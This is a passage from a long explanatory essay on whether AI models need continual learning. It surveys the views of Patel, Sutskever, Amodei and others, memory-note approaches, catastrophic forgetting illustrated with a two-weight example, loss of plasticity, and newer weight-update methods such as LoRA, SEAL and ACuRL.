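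Patel offers slow adoption as evidence that models lack something important. He dismisses as "cope" the common explanation that firms take a long time to adopt any new technology. He argues that a model with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages in minutes, and an employer could copy one that already worked well instead of taking a risk on someone new. Since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, firms would gladly spend trillions on such models.

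Even if low spending shows that models lack something, that something may not be learning. Greenblatt thought that in mid-2025 most useful tasks exposed other weaknesses. In software, for example, models did worse than people given three hours, usually because the models got confused or were bad at carrying out a series of actions. Patel's hundred hours are better evidence against the idea that firms are merely slow to adopt models, because he badly wanted the models to work. But he was only one user, and the models he used are now old.

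A fair test would compare a model with a new employee on the first day and again after six months. If the model is worse on the first day, its failure to learn cannot fully explain why it is less useful. If it is equal on the first day but far behind after six months, Patel is right about that job.

### A fifteen-year-old with no profession

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks that developers should aim to build a fast learner instead of a finished expert. In the November 2025 interview, he told Patel that the term "AGI" arose as a reaction to programs that could play chess and do nothing else. Training on huge amounts of text then improved models at almost everything at once, and people came to imagine AGI as a mind that could already do every job. By that standard, Sutskever said, humans are not AGIs, because they lack a huge amount of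 knowledge and rely on continual learning.

He would rather build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a brilliant and eager student who knows very little and could become a programmer or a doctor. After its release, it would go through a period of trial and error at work. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. Such a system could do badly in an exam on its first day and still be more valuable than a fixed model that passed.

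An AI that learns on the job might be far more valuable than any human learner. Patel pointed out that people cannot merge their brains, but copies of a model working in different jobs might pool what they learn until one model could do all of those jobs. Sutskever agreed that this could bring very rapid economic growth, but said the speed was hard to predict.

Sutskever points to people as evidence that fast learning is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn, because she can tell how well she is doing. He concedes that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming, which their distant ancestors never did, so he infers that the brain has a better general method of learning. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since evolution could have prepared people for mathematics indirectly,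 by making them good at language and planning.

Some critics of current AI draw a stronger conclusion from the same gap and, like Chollet, deny that fixed skills learned from vast amounts of data count as general intelligence. Their favourite example is AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The self-play alone was over 2,500 times as much practice as a person would get by playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. AlphaStar could beat a professional in a short match, but a person who played it a hundred times could learn its patterns and adapt, while its own play stayed the same.

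On this view, letting a model keep learning after release would not help much unless it could learn from the few examples that a workplace provides. An accounts department might deal with one large bankruptcy a year. A clerk can learn a good deal from the first, but a system that needed 2,500 examples would have to wait 2,500 years.

But AlphaStar is a poor guide to how slowly today's systems learn. It dates from 2019 and was trained only on StarCraft, whereas a language model can often pick up a pattern from three invoices in its context. Some of these critics also said in 2025 that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any science, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 have refuted. To defend the rest of the argument, they would have to show that current systems need far more examples than people do to learn a new task at work.

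### Patel and Sutskever in 2026

In August 2026, Patel still held that AI systems cannot do whole jobs as well as people if they have to rely on text files passed from session to session. He also strengthened his saxophone story by having the students write the notes themselves, as AI agents do, and making the line outside the music hall endless. Even so, he says, they could never write notes that would let the next student play well on the first attempt.

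Patel's forecasts have not changed much. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that his own estimate was the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. In December, Patel predicted that companies would release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

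He did change his mind about the business consequences. In December, he thought rivals would quickly copy any breakthrough and competition would stay fierce. By August, he expected continual learning to give the leading companies a lasting advantage, because changing models would be like firing an employee who had spent months getting to know the firm. For now, he says, he can start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. But this doesn't prove the models have learned nothing about the project, since he can give one model's notes to the other.

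A paid advertisement on the page for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, contrasts with his complaints of the year before. According to the advertisement, his team uses an agent called Grok Bot as a producer. When an editor posts a rough cut of an interview, the agent opens the transcript and finds the moments that Patel's notes refer to. Advertisements are weak evidence of how well a product works. Even if this one is accurate, matching notes to a transcript is one of an editor's many tasks, and Patel always expected fixed models to take over such tasks.

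Sutskever's views are harder to follow because SSI is secretive. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, said in August that SSI had published no research in two years, and that for a long time Sutskever's interviews were the only public account of what it was building. The article also repeated a rumour that a company outside the top tier had made a breakthrough in continual learning, and linked it to SSI's first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) likewise reported that a launch might be close. The source of the rumour admitted that it was unverified, so it is not good evidence that SSI has built the fast learner Sutskever described.

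## The case that a fixed model with memory is enough

Nathan Lambert, who works at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks Patel is asking language models to be too much like people. In his August 2025 reply in Interconnects, he compares AI companies to aircraft makers who gave up trying to build a bird long ago and now want to turn the Wright brothers' machine into a Boeing 737. He says language models will learn continually, but not in the way people do.

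Lambert called Patel's trouble with his podcast "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". A human editor knows the channel's old episodes and has months of messages from Patel to go on. Lambert knew of nobody who had put everything relevant to their job into a form a model could easily read. Such material might not take up much room, since by GPT-5 Pro's estimate everything Lambert had published in his newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which some models of the time could already hold in their context. He expected better software for managing such material in 2026 and, perhaps in 2027, in-context learning that would feel like rapid adaptation.

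Continual learning could be both easy to build and necessary, so Dario Amodei's remark in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seems doesn't support the view that a fixed model is enough. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, which doesn't support that view either, for the same reason. Douglas's prediction is also hard to judge, because AI systems did begin to improve with practice in 2026 but he hadn't said how much improvement would be satisfying.

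Amodei went further in February 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him whether AI needs to learn on the job, and he replied that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He wasn't sure, but he expected them to achieve most of that and to bring in trillions of dollars. He also thought there was a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway. That same month, he suggested that leaving out continual learning might be one way to keep AI systems safe.

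*Perspectives on continual learning* (2026) belongs to a series of LessWrong posts that treats continual learning as a matter of degree. Early forms already exist, such as the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session and can add to. According to the series, AI may advance a long way without a breakthrough in continual learning, but some kinds of learning will probably require changes to the weights. In the series' small survey of AI safety researchers, five of seven gave less than even odds that continual learners would be widespread within three years, but four of six thought that the first AI able to do most paid work would probably be a continual learner. Some of this disagreement may be about words, since two comments objected that the survey's definition seemed to exclude a model that writes skills for itself.

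### Fifty days of notes

Amodei's best example is programming. An engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. He says that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. When Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it would look through his earlier projects and find, for instance, that a dataset had needed an extra step before a certain tool could use it. Ball couldn't see why this shouldn't count as learning on the job.

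Patel objected that programming is unusual, because the code serves as an external memory. Amodei answered that this was his point, since reading the files is enough if they contain everything a newcomer has to learn. This is a good answer for programming, but it leaves open how many other jobs have such files. The manager's unspoken rule about large invoices, for example, isn't in any file until the model writes it down.

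*When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong essay from early 2026, describes how a model could keep notes on its work. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, such as "this company prefers German", and a much longer account of what it did and learned. The memories always stay in its context, while the longer account goes into a file it can read when needed.

The essay illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task, leaving 500,000 tokens for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the space lasts 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model, which inherits and compresses the memories and perhaps has a longer context. If the model adds only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days.

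The weak point is the compression. Suppose the context never grows and each new model, arriving every 50 days, halves the memories it inherits. The model can continue indefinitely only if it adds no more than 5,000 tokens a day, because at that rate the total levels off just below 500,000. But after ten releases, or 500 days, a 1,000-token memory has shrunk to about one token on average. In practice the model would have to drop most of its old memories or move them into the files. It would then have to know when to look something up, which is difficult if it has forgotten that there is anything to find.

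Longer contexts would ease the problem. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Six months at work is about 1,000 hours, though in few jobs does every hour include something worth remembering. Patel pointed out that models seem to get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei blamed this partly on developers who train a model on short contexts and then let customers use long ones. He regards lengthening contexts as an engineering problem, mostly that of finding enough computer memory to serve them.

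Models also have to get better at taking notes. A model must guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know and how that copy will react to what it reads. The essay's author found that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up a note about apples in unrelated conversations. The author proposes having a model finish a task and write notes, giving the notes to a new copy, and rewarding the model for how well both do, with a small penalty for length. Most of the new copy's tasks would be similar to the first, but about a tenth would be quite different, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. The author hadn't tried this. In Engram's experiment, models improved at using a fixed set of notes, which suggests that training can at least improve how models use notes.

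Notes have a clear advantage over changes to the weights because they can be reused with a new model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a firm that trains its own knowledge into a model must repeat the training every few months, when a better model comes out, or keep using the older one. In February 2026 he expected notes and skill files to be "plenty good enough", and thought this would be clear within the year.

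The best objection to notes, which Patel's saxophone story raised, is that they may not pass on skill. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a copy of the same essay with readers' comments, one commenter applies this objection to chess. The commenter says a model can learn the rules from its context but can't learn to play as well as the best humans from the amount of data they use. Few jobs require that level of skill, but the commenter is more worried about work such as research, where people have to become fluent in a theory while they are still developing it. The author replies that a model could play a newly invented game and write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, which would help the next copy play better. The author also suggests that people may need to absorb what they know only because they can work with about ten things at once, while a model can work with a million.

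This disagreement can be tested. If the author is right, a fixed model's work at one firm should keep improving for months as its notes accumulate, and a newer model should get more out of the same notes. If the commenter is right, the work should improve early, as the model picks up names, rules and preferences, and then level off. The model would keep making beginner's mistakes at anything that takes practice.

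### House prices and fan fiction

A model needs fewer notes if little of what it encounters is new to it. Amodei bases his confidence in broad training on the early models at OpenAI, where he used to work. GPT-1, as he remembers it, was trained on a fairly small collection of fiction and was poor at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough statistical analysis that nobody had taught it to do for that list.

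Amodei expects the same to happen with reinforcement learning. Developers started with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming and are now adding many other tasks. Patel complains about the money spent on practice environments, and Amodei replies that their purpose is to provide variety. Developers are not trying to cover every program, just as they did not try to show a model every possible sentence.

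He admits it is puzzling that models are trained on trillions of words, far more than any person reads. His explanation is that a network starts with random weights, while evolution has already organised a baby's brain. He therefore places a model's training somewhere between human evolution and a human lifetime of learning, and in-context learning somewhere between people's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, it is unfair to compare all of a model's training with one person's schooling. But his analogy doesn't show that in-context learning can do everything that months of experience do for a person, and he describes in-context learning as a little weaker and shorter-term than learning on the job.

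*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, another LessWrong essay, gives a reason to doubt that broad training and a good memory are enough. It argues that in-context learning probably recombines ideas that a model already has, while changing the weights might let the model form new ones. It grants, though, that AI may not need to learn as people do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Lambert himself says that his kind of continual learning may not lead to superintelligence, and that some work, such as new biological research, calls for behaviour that models must learn from scratch because no huge record of it exists online.

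If the systems produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 by recombining old ideas, the proofs suggest that this method can achieve a great deal, at least where a computer can check the result. Amodei is almost certain that models will also master tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but these tasks are his main remaining doubt.

If broad training works as he expects, a model should do well on its first attempt in an environment that designers built after its training and kept secret. Each new release should also narrow the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If models kept failing in each new kind of environment until a developer trained them on it, that would be evidence against his view.

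### One skill at a time

Developers might not need models to generalise well. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion even though it couldn't learn chess as a person does. Developers could likewise work out how to train each valuable skill and add it to the model, until few were missing. This is cheap for widely used skills. If training a skill costs £1 million and 100,000 firms use it, each firm's share is £10.

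This also shows a limit of the approach. If only one laboratory needs a skill, such as reading the biologist's slides, only one customer will pay for it. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares paying experts billions of dollars to write questions and model answers with building the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down experts' reasoning as rules. Robotics has the same problem, because developers have to visit a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes.

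Supporters of this approach answer that developers could start by training models to do AI research. Millions of automated researchers could then work out how to make a system that learns like a person. Patel compares this to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how such learning works. But designers can build something with an ability they lack, as the engineers who built the first aeroplanes did with flight.

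It is harder to say whether this is happening. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Faster development doesn't mean that AI has found a better way to learn, since companies can also use the extra speed to add skills one by one.

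If models need separate training for each skill, they should improve sharply at the tasks developers train them on and hardly at all at others. If Amodei is right about broad training, they should also improve at tasks no developer had in mind.

### A million clerks and one model

A clerk who discovers that apostrophes block payments can tell her colleagues, but clerks at other firms have to discover it themselves. An AI company could train the next version of its model on the records of a million copies, which would give every copy the lesson at once. Millidge imagines agents that specialise in different jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind", which condenses it into a single model.

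The interval between versions could also become very short. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has trained a model on its users' sessions and updated it as often as every five hours. *When Memories Get Good* points out that if the interval keeps shrinking, the process eventually works just like continual learning. The approach would then succeed in practice, but only because the model was no longer fixed.

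More copies don't bring a proportional gain, however. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand much less. He doubts that the millionth will see anything important that the others have missed.

Some of what a deployed model encounters may matter only to the firm using it. Suppose half of all firms want a manager to approve invoices above £1,000 and the other half set the limit at £10,000. A model trained on many firms' records can learn that firms usually have a limit and that it should ask what it is. It can't learn from those records which limit applies at a firm that wasn't included. nathom's *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* similarly distinguishes a model of how the world works from knowledge of its present state. Monthly training on successful coding sessions would improve the first, but the model would still have to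 find out how far a particular project had got.

Many firms also won't let AI companies train on their private records. Patel expects the AI companies to offer discounts to customers who agree and perhaps refuse their best models to those who don't. If this works, the shared model will contain more information about each firm, and the AI companies will have to keep it from revealing one customer's secrets to another. *When Memories Get Good* avoids this problem by keeping private information in the firm's own notes and out of training. That seems sensible, but it means that pooling records can't replace notes, so the case for a fixed model needs both.

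Pooled lessons may also arrive late. The writer of Gwern.net, commenting in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, noted that people were using Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 although it knew about the world only up to May 2025. More frequent releases wouldn't help much. If a model's information is 270 days old at release and a new model comes out every 50 days, the information is on average 295 days old while the model is in use. Releasing twice as often would reduce that only to about 283 days. The developer would have to shorten the delay before release, as Cursor has done for coding sessions. The commenter suggests publishing one's notes online so that the next model will learn them, but this wouldn't suit a firm that needs to keep its notes on a supplier dispute private.

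Safety checks can lengthen the delay. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it publicly until June. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

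If the pause lasts, it could help separate the effect of notes from the effect of new releases, since customers normally get both at once. An agent at a firm that uses Claude can keep adding to its notes, but it won't get a better model to read them. If its work keeps improving, the cause is probably the notes and the software that manages them. If the improvement stops, most of it probably came from the new models.

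## Whether an AI system's weights must change for it to learn

Many researchers doubt that a model can learn as much by relying on notes, without changing its weights, as a clerk whose brain changes as she learns her job. But fixed weights alone don't show that the model can't learn, because one can describe every learner as a fixed system.

### Keeping a guess or keeping a list

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by David Abel and colleagues, describes problems whose best agents never stop learning. It defines an agent as a function from its history, meaning everything it has observed and done, to its next action. Both a frozen network and one that retrains itself every night fit this definition. The retraining network's starting weights and training procedure never change, and together with its history they determine its weights the next day, apart from any random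 choices.

The halfway learner, which tracked a flipping number by moving its guess halfway to each new answer, can store only its current guess and overwrite it at every step, like a network whose weights change. It can also keep a list of all the answers and apply a fixed formula to them, like a frozen model reading its notes. The formula adds half the latest answer, a quarter of the one before, an eighth of the one before that, and so on. If the first guess is 0, the two versions always make the same guesses.

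After 1,000 steps, the first version stores one number, while the second stores 1,000 and does more arithmetic for each guess. The second version could drop all but the last ten answers and still be off by no more than about 0.001. But an agent that kept only its guess could not discover from its records that the number flips every 20 steps, as an agent with the full list could. Changing the weights compresses experience so that using it takes little computation, but the details are lost before anyone knows which of them will matter. The dispute is therefore about how much each kind of storage can hold, what resources it uses, and how far experience can be compressed without losing something important.

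Whether an agent has stopped learning also depends on how one describes it. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that, under Abel and colleagues' definition, one first chooses a set of base behaviours, and an agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one of them permanently. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats a learning rule as a map from the agent's history to the policy it uses at that moment. The halfway learner never stops learning if the base behaviours are constant guesses, but it counts as having stopped from the start if "move halfway" is a base behaviour. Whether a frozen model that reads its notes has stopped learning depends on the choice of base behaviours in the same way.

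### Filling up the context

A language model processes its context in layers, each building on the one below. For every token, it stores some of the numbers each layer computes in a key-value cache, so that it can use them when it processes later tokens. In-context learning happens in this cache. The cache grows in proportion to the context, and Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, points out that it can soon take up more memory than the model's weights. If the weights take 200 gigabytes and each token adds 200 kilobytes, the cache is as big as the weights at a million tokens. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache.

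A system that relies on its context typically fails when the context fills up and it discards something it needed. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* use a grid of 64 by 64 squares. If each square took one token, 244 pictures of the grid would fill a context of a million tokens. A team at Duke University avoided this problem by letting the model write Python code that fetched only the parts of the history it needed. Scores on the games also depend heavily on what the harness keeps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compressing the context.

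### A linear algebra textbook

Even an unlimited context might not be enough for a model to keep learning with fixed weights. Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it. Suppose a developer trains a network to imitate a learner whose weights change over millions of steps. When training ends, the imitator's weights freeze, so it must reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. He calls his point narrow and warns readers not to infer from it that language models can't reach superintelligence.

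In a thought experiment that Byrnes often uses, a developer trains a model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that grew out of it, then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Nearly every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar idea to another, and nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding how to multiply matrices. A student's brain changes as she rereads the book over several weeks, whereas the model uses the same weights for every token it produces, and for each one it has only as many steps as it has layers to make sense of the book.

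A reader commenting on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* replied that the model can write notes to itself. Each token it produces goes back in at the first layer, so a conclusion that took all the layers to reach can become the starting point for the next pass. The model could write an explanation of matrices especially suited to it, and the cache would then serve the same purpose as changed weights. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write such explanations, though the reader agreed that the models of the time were bad at this. Byrnes answered that the notes are just extra pages of the textbook, and that if no textbook can explain eigenvectors to the model within one pass through its layers, no notes can either.

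The disagreement is about whether a good enough explanation exists. Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment. He also relied on mathematicians' impression that language models had not produced useful new concepts. Models have since proved some famous conjectures, but this is only indirect evidence against him, because they had learned the relevant branches of mathematics in training.

His argument matters most for work that requires a whole new body of ideas. A model has already learned what suppliers, payments and approvals are, so it may need only a page of notes to use unfamiliar accounting software. The reader similarly thought that AI research still had plenty to discover with existing concepts.

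### Notes that never arrive

External memory has almost unlimited room, and people can read and correct it. It can also hold programs, which a model can run without working out the method again. It typically fails when the right note doesn't reach the model at the right time.

*Continual-ARC* (2026), a test of whether agents acquire skills over a working lifetime, included a model that had written down a rule for every task. Its harness, prime-agent, showed it only six notes at a time and chose them before receiving the task. When the model returned to tasks it had seen before, it was shown the relevant rule only 40 times out of 154. Another harness, hermes-agent, loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that made no difference to the effort required. *Continual-ARC* attributes these problems to both the model's poor judgement about what to save and the harnesses' instructions.

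Better software could make up for much of what a model can't learn while its weights stay fixed. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a model that scored 13.3% on its own on the public *ARC-AGI-3* games scored 85.1% in a harness with a memory and a program that modelled each game. But better retrieval can't help with knowledge that nobody has managed to write down, such as the judgement of a good video editor.

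### Small added weights

An adapter can store some of what notes leave out. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose one part of a network is a table *W* of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, 16 million in all. The developer keeps *W* fixed and trains two smaller tables, *B* (4,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,000). The network then uses *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* contain only 64,000 weights, 0.4% as many as *W*, and removing them restores the old model exactly.

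Because *BA* can change *W* only in a limited number of directions, an adapter can't store everything that full training could. "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues that Gwern.net lists in its *‘continual learning’ directory*, reports that a model trained with an adapter learns less than one trained in full but also forgets less of what it already knew.

Making an adapter normally requires training. Sakana AI has tried to avoid this with Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces an adapter for it. A commenter cited this to Byrnes as evidence that language models are catching up, but Byrnes replied that it isn't what he means by "real" continual learning. Adapters also work only with the model they were made for, unlike notes.

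Some systems change their weights only for the task at hand. In test-time training, a system might adjust an adapter on three worked examples, solve a fourth problem and then discard the adjustment.

### Forgetting with two weights

Training all of a model's weights allows it to change the most, but also creates the greatest risk of damaging what it already knows. A model with only two weights can illustrate how this damage happens.

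Suppose the model has to predict whether a document needs the manager's approval. Its input is *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂), where *x*₁ is 1 if the document is an invoice and *x*₂ is 1 if the amount is above the manager's limit. The prediction is *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the right answer is 1 if the document needs approval and 0 if it doesn't.

Task A is a large invoice, so *x* = (1, 1) and the answer is 1. Both weights start at zero. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the two rise together until the prediction is right, at *w* = (0.5, 0.5). Half of the prediction now comes from the document being an invoice and half from its size.

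Task B is a small invoice, so *x* = (1, 0) and the answer is 0. Only *w*₁ affects this prediction, so only *w*₁ changes, and training stops at *w* = (0, 0.5). The model now gets task B exactly right, but its prediction for a large invoice has dropped from 1 to 0.5. The tasks don't contradict each other, since the weights *w* = (0, 1), which make the prediction depend only on size, would solve both.

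The model can find those weights if training keeps returning to the old example. The simplest way is to alternate between the two tasks:

| Round | Weights after task A | Weights after task B | Prediction for a large invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.125, 0.875) | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 |
| 4 | (0.0625, 0.9375) | (0, 0.9375) | 0.9375 |

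Each round halves the remaining error. Mixing both examples into every training step, which researchers call replay, leads to the same weights, (0, 1), because no other pair has zero error on both examples.

Another remedy is to allow only weight changes that preserve the old answer. The prediction for task A stays at 1 as long as *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, so training must add to *w*₂ whatever it subtracts from *w*₁. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), training on task B then moves the weights directly to (0, 1). Hou and colleagues describe several methods of this type, which let a network protect old skills without storing all the old examples.

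The two-weight model had enough capacity for both tasks and forgot only because it learned them one after the other. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* reports that networks that forget when they learn two tasks in sequence can usually do both if they train on them together. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, instead regards forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to make room for new information. The two-weight model can also run out of capacity. Suppose task C is a quotation for a large sum, which isn't an invoice and needs no approval. Then *x* = (0, 1) and the answer is 0, which requires *w*₂ = 0. No pair of weights satisfies A, B and C. Replay prevents the first kind of forgetting, but a model with too little capacity needs more weights or somewhere else to store information.

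Replay also works with language models. Hou and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues on models with roughly 405 million and 10 billion weights. Mixing a small amount of old text into the new and adjusting the size of the training steps let the models learn the new material with almost no loss on the old. Zheng and colleagues found that a model that appears to have forgotten something may still have the knowledge but no longer apply it to the task, and that freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevents this.

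Replay doesn't solve the shortage of new data. A day's work at one firm may contain only a few useful lessons, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that training on so little usually leads to forgetting or very small updates.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that remembers everything may still become bad at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that this problem can be severe.

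Researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, to make a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task in turn, a network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others. It got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values, or worse. Since the tasks were no harder, the network must have become worse at learning.

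In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, with the old pictures always available. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100 kinds.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm, which developers also use to train language models on human feedback, did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed on every attempt.

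Inside the networks, many units had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing them. It gives each unit a usefulness score *u*, which it updates at every step:

*u* ← 0.99 *u* + 0.01 · |output| · (sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that total 2 contributes 1, while one with an output of 0.01 and the same weights contributes 0.02. Every so often, the algorithm gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units start with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects them from being replaced for a while. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. A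 penalty on large weights also helped in many cases. Loss of plasticity is therefore a defect of standard training methods, not of neural networks as such.

These networks were small and had nothing to do with language. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Practice in other languages helped the larger models at first, but every model eventually got slower. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

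*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · *P*^0.83

where *P* is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by only about 77%. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

Losing the ability to learn isn't much of a concern for a model that learns only from its own job. At a million tokens a day, it would take about 4,900 years to process 1.8 trillion tokens. But developers already train models on trillions of tokens before release, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same loss in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together. A small model may therefore have lost some of its ability to learn by the time it starts work. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for models thousands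 of times larger than those they tested.

Experiments that change tasks suddenly may also overstate the problem. Liu and Mou's *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) compared abrupt changes of task with gradual ones, for instance by slowly replacing examples of the old task with examples of the new. Networks kept their ability to learn much longer when the change was gradual. Liu and Mou note that much real change happens this way. The word "sick" acquired the meaning "cool" while people still used it to mean "ill". Other changes are more abrupt, as when a firm switches its accounting software over a weekend.

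Researchers still disagree about what causes loss of plasticity. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) attributes it to a change in the shape of the network's error surface, and proposes a training penalty that works at least as well as earlier remedies. Continual backpropagation doesn't help everywhere, either. In the simulated robot tasks of *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), adding it to an existing method generally didn't improve performance, apparently because the agents struggled mainly to keep old skills rather than to acquire new ones.

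### Newer ways to change the weights

While an ordinary language model is in use, its activations change with every token and its weights don't change at all. *Nested Learning* adds blocks of memory that update at different frequencies between these two extremes. One block might change with every sentence, another every hour and a third every month, so that a passing detail needn't disturb what the slowest block has stored. Behrouz and colleagues used this design to build Hope, a model that can also modify how it learns. They report that Hope improves continual learning and the handling of long contexts while remaining competitive as a general model.

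Other methods change what the model trains on. Self-adapting language models (SEAL), which researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, write their own training material. A model might read a passage, write down its implications and train on them. If it can then answer questions about the passage without seeing it, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write that kind of material again. However, old skills could still deteriorate as the updates accumulated.

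On-policy distillation is meant to reduce that damage. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to copy examples that someone else wrote. These may differ from the model's own work in many ways that don't matter, such as tone or layout, and training changes the model in those ways too. In on-policy distillation, the model makes its own attempt, and a teacher model judges it token by token. Training then corrects what the model does by itself, which changes the model less. According to Hou and colleagues, methods that train on a model's own attempts tend to cause noticeably less forgetting. The teacher can be the same model with a worked example in its context, in which case training moves a lesson from the context into the weights.

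Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, applied reinforcement learning to agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen. Their system, ACuRL, needs no examples from people:

1. The agent explores a program freely and looks through documents that the researchers collected from the web.
2. A task generator uses these experiences to invent tasks for the agent to practise.
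3. An automatic judge compares the state of the program before and after each attempt, checks screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded.
4. The generator makes harder versions of the tasks the agent has mastered, splits up those that defeat it, and the cycle begins again.

Xue and colleagues studied how practice changed an agent's performance on six programs, including a spreadsheet, an email client and an astronomy program. Success rates rose by 3 to 29 percentage points on the programs the agent practised, without catastrophic forgetting on the others. Only about 20% of the parameters changed substantially, which may help explain the lack of forgetting. Practice also recovered some of the performance lost when the software changed to a new version or a different operating system.

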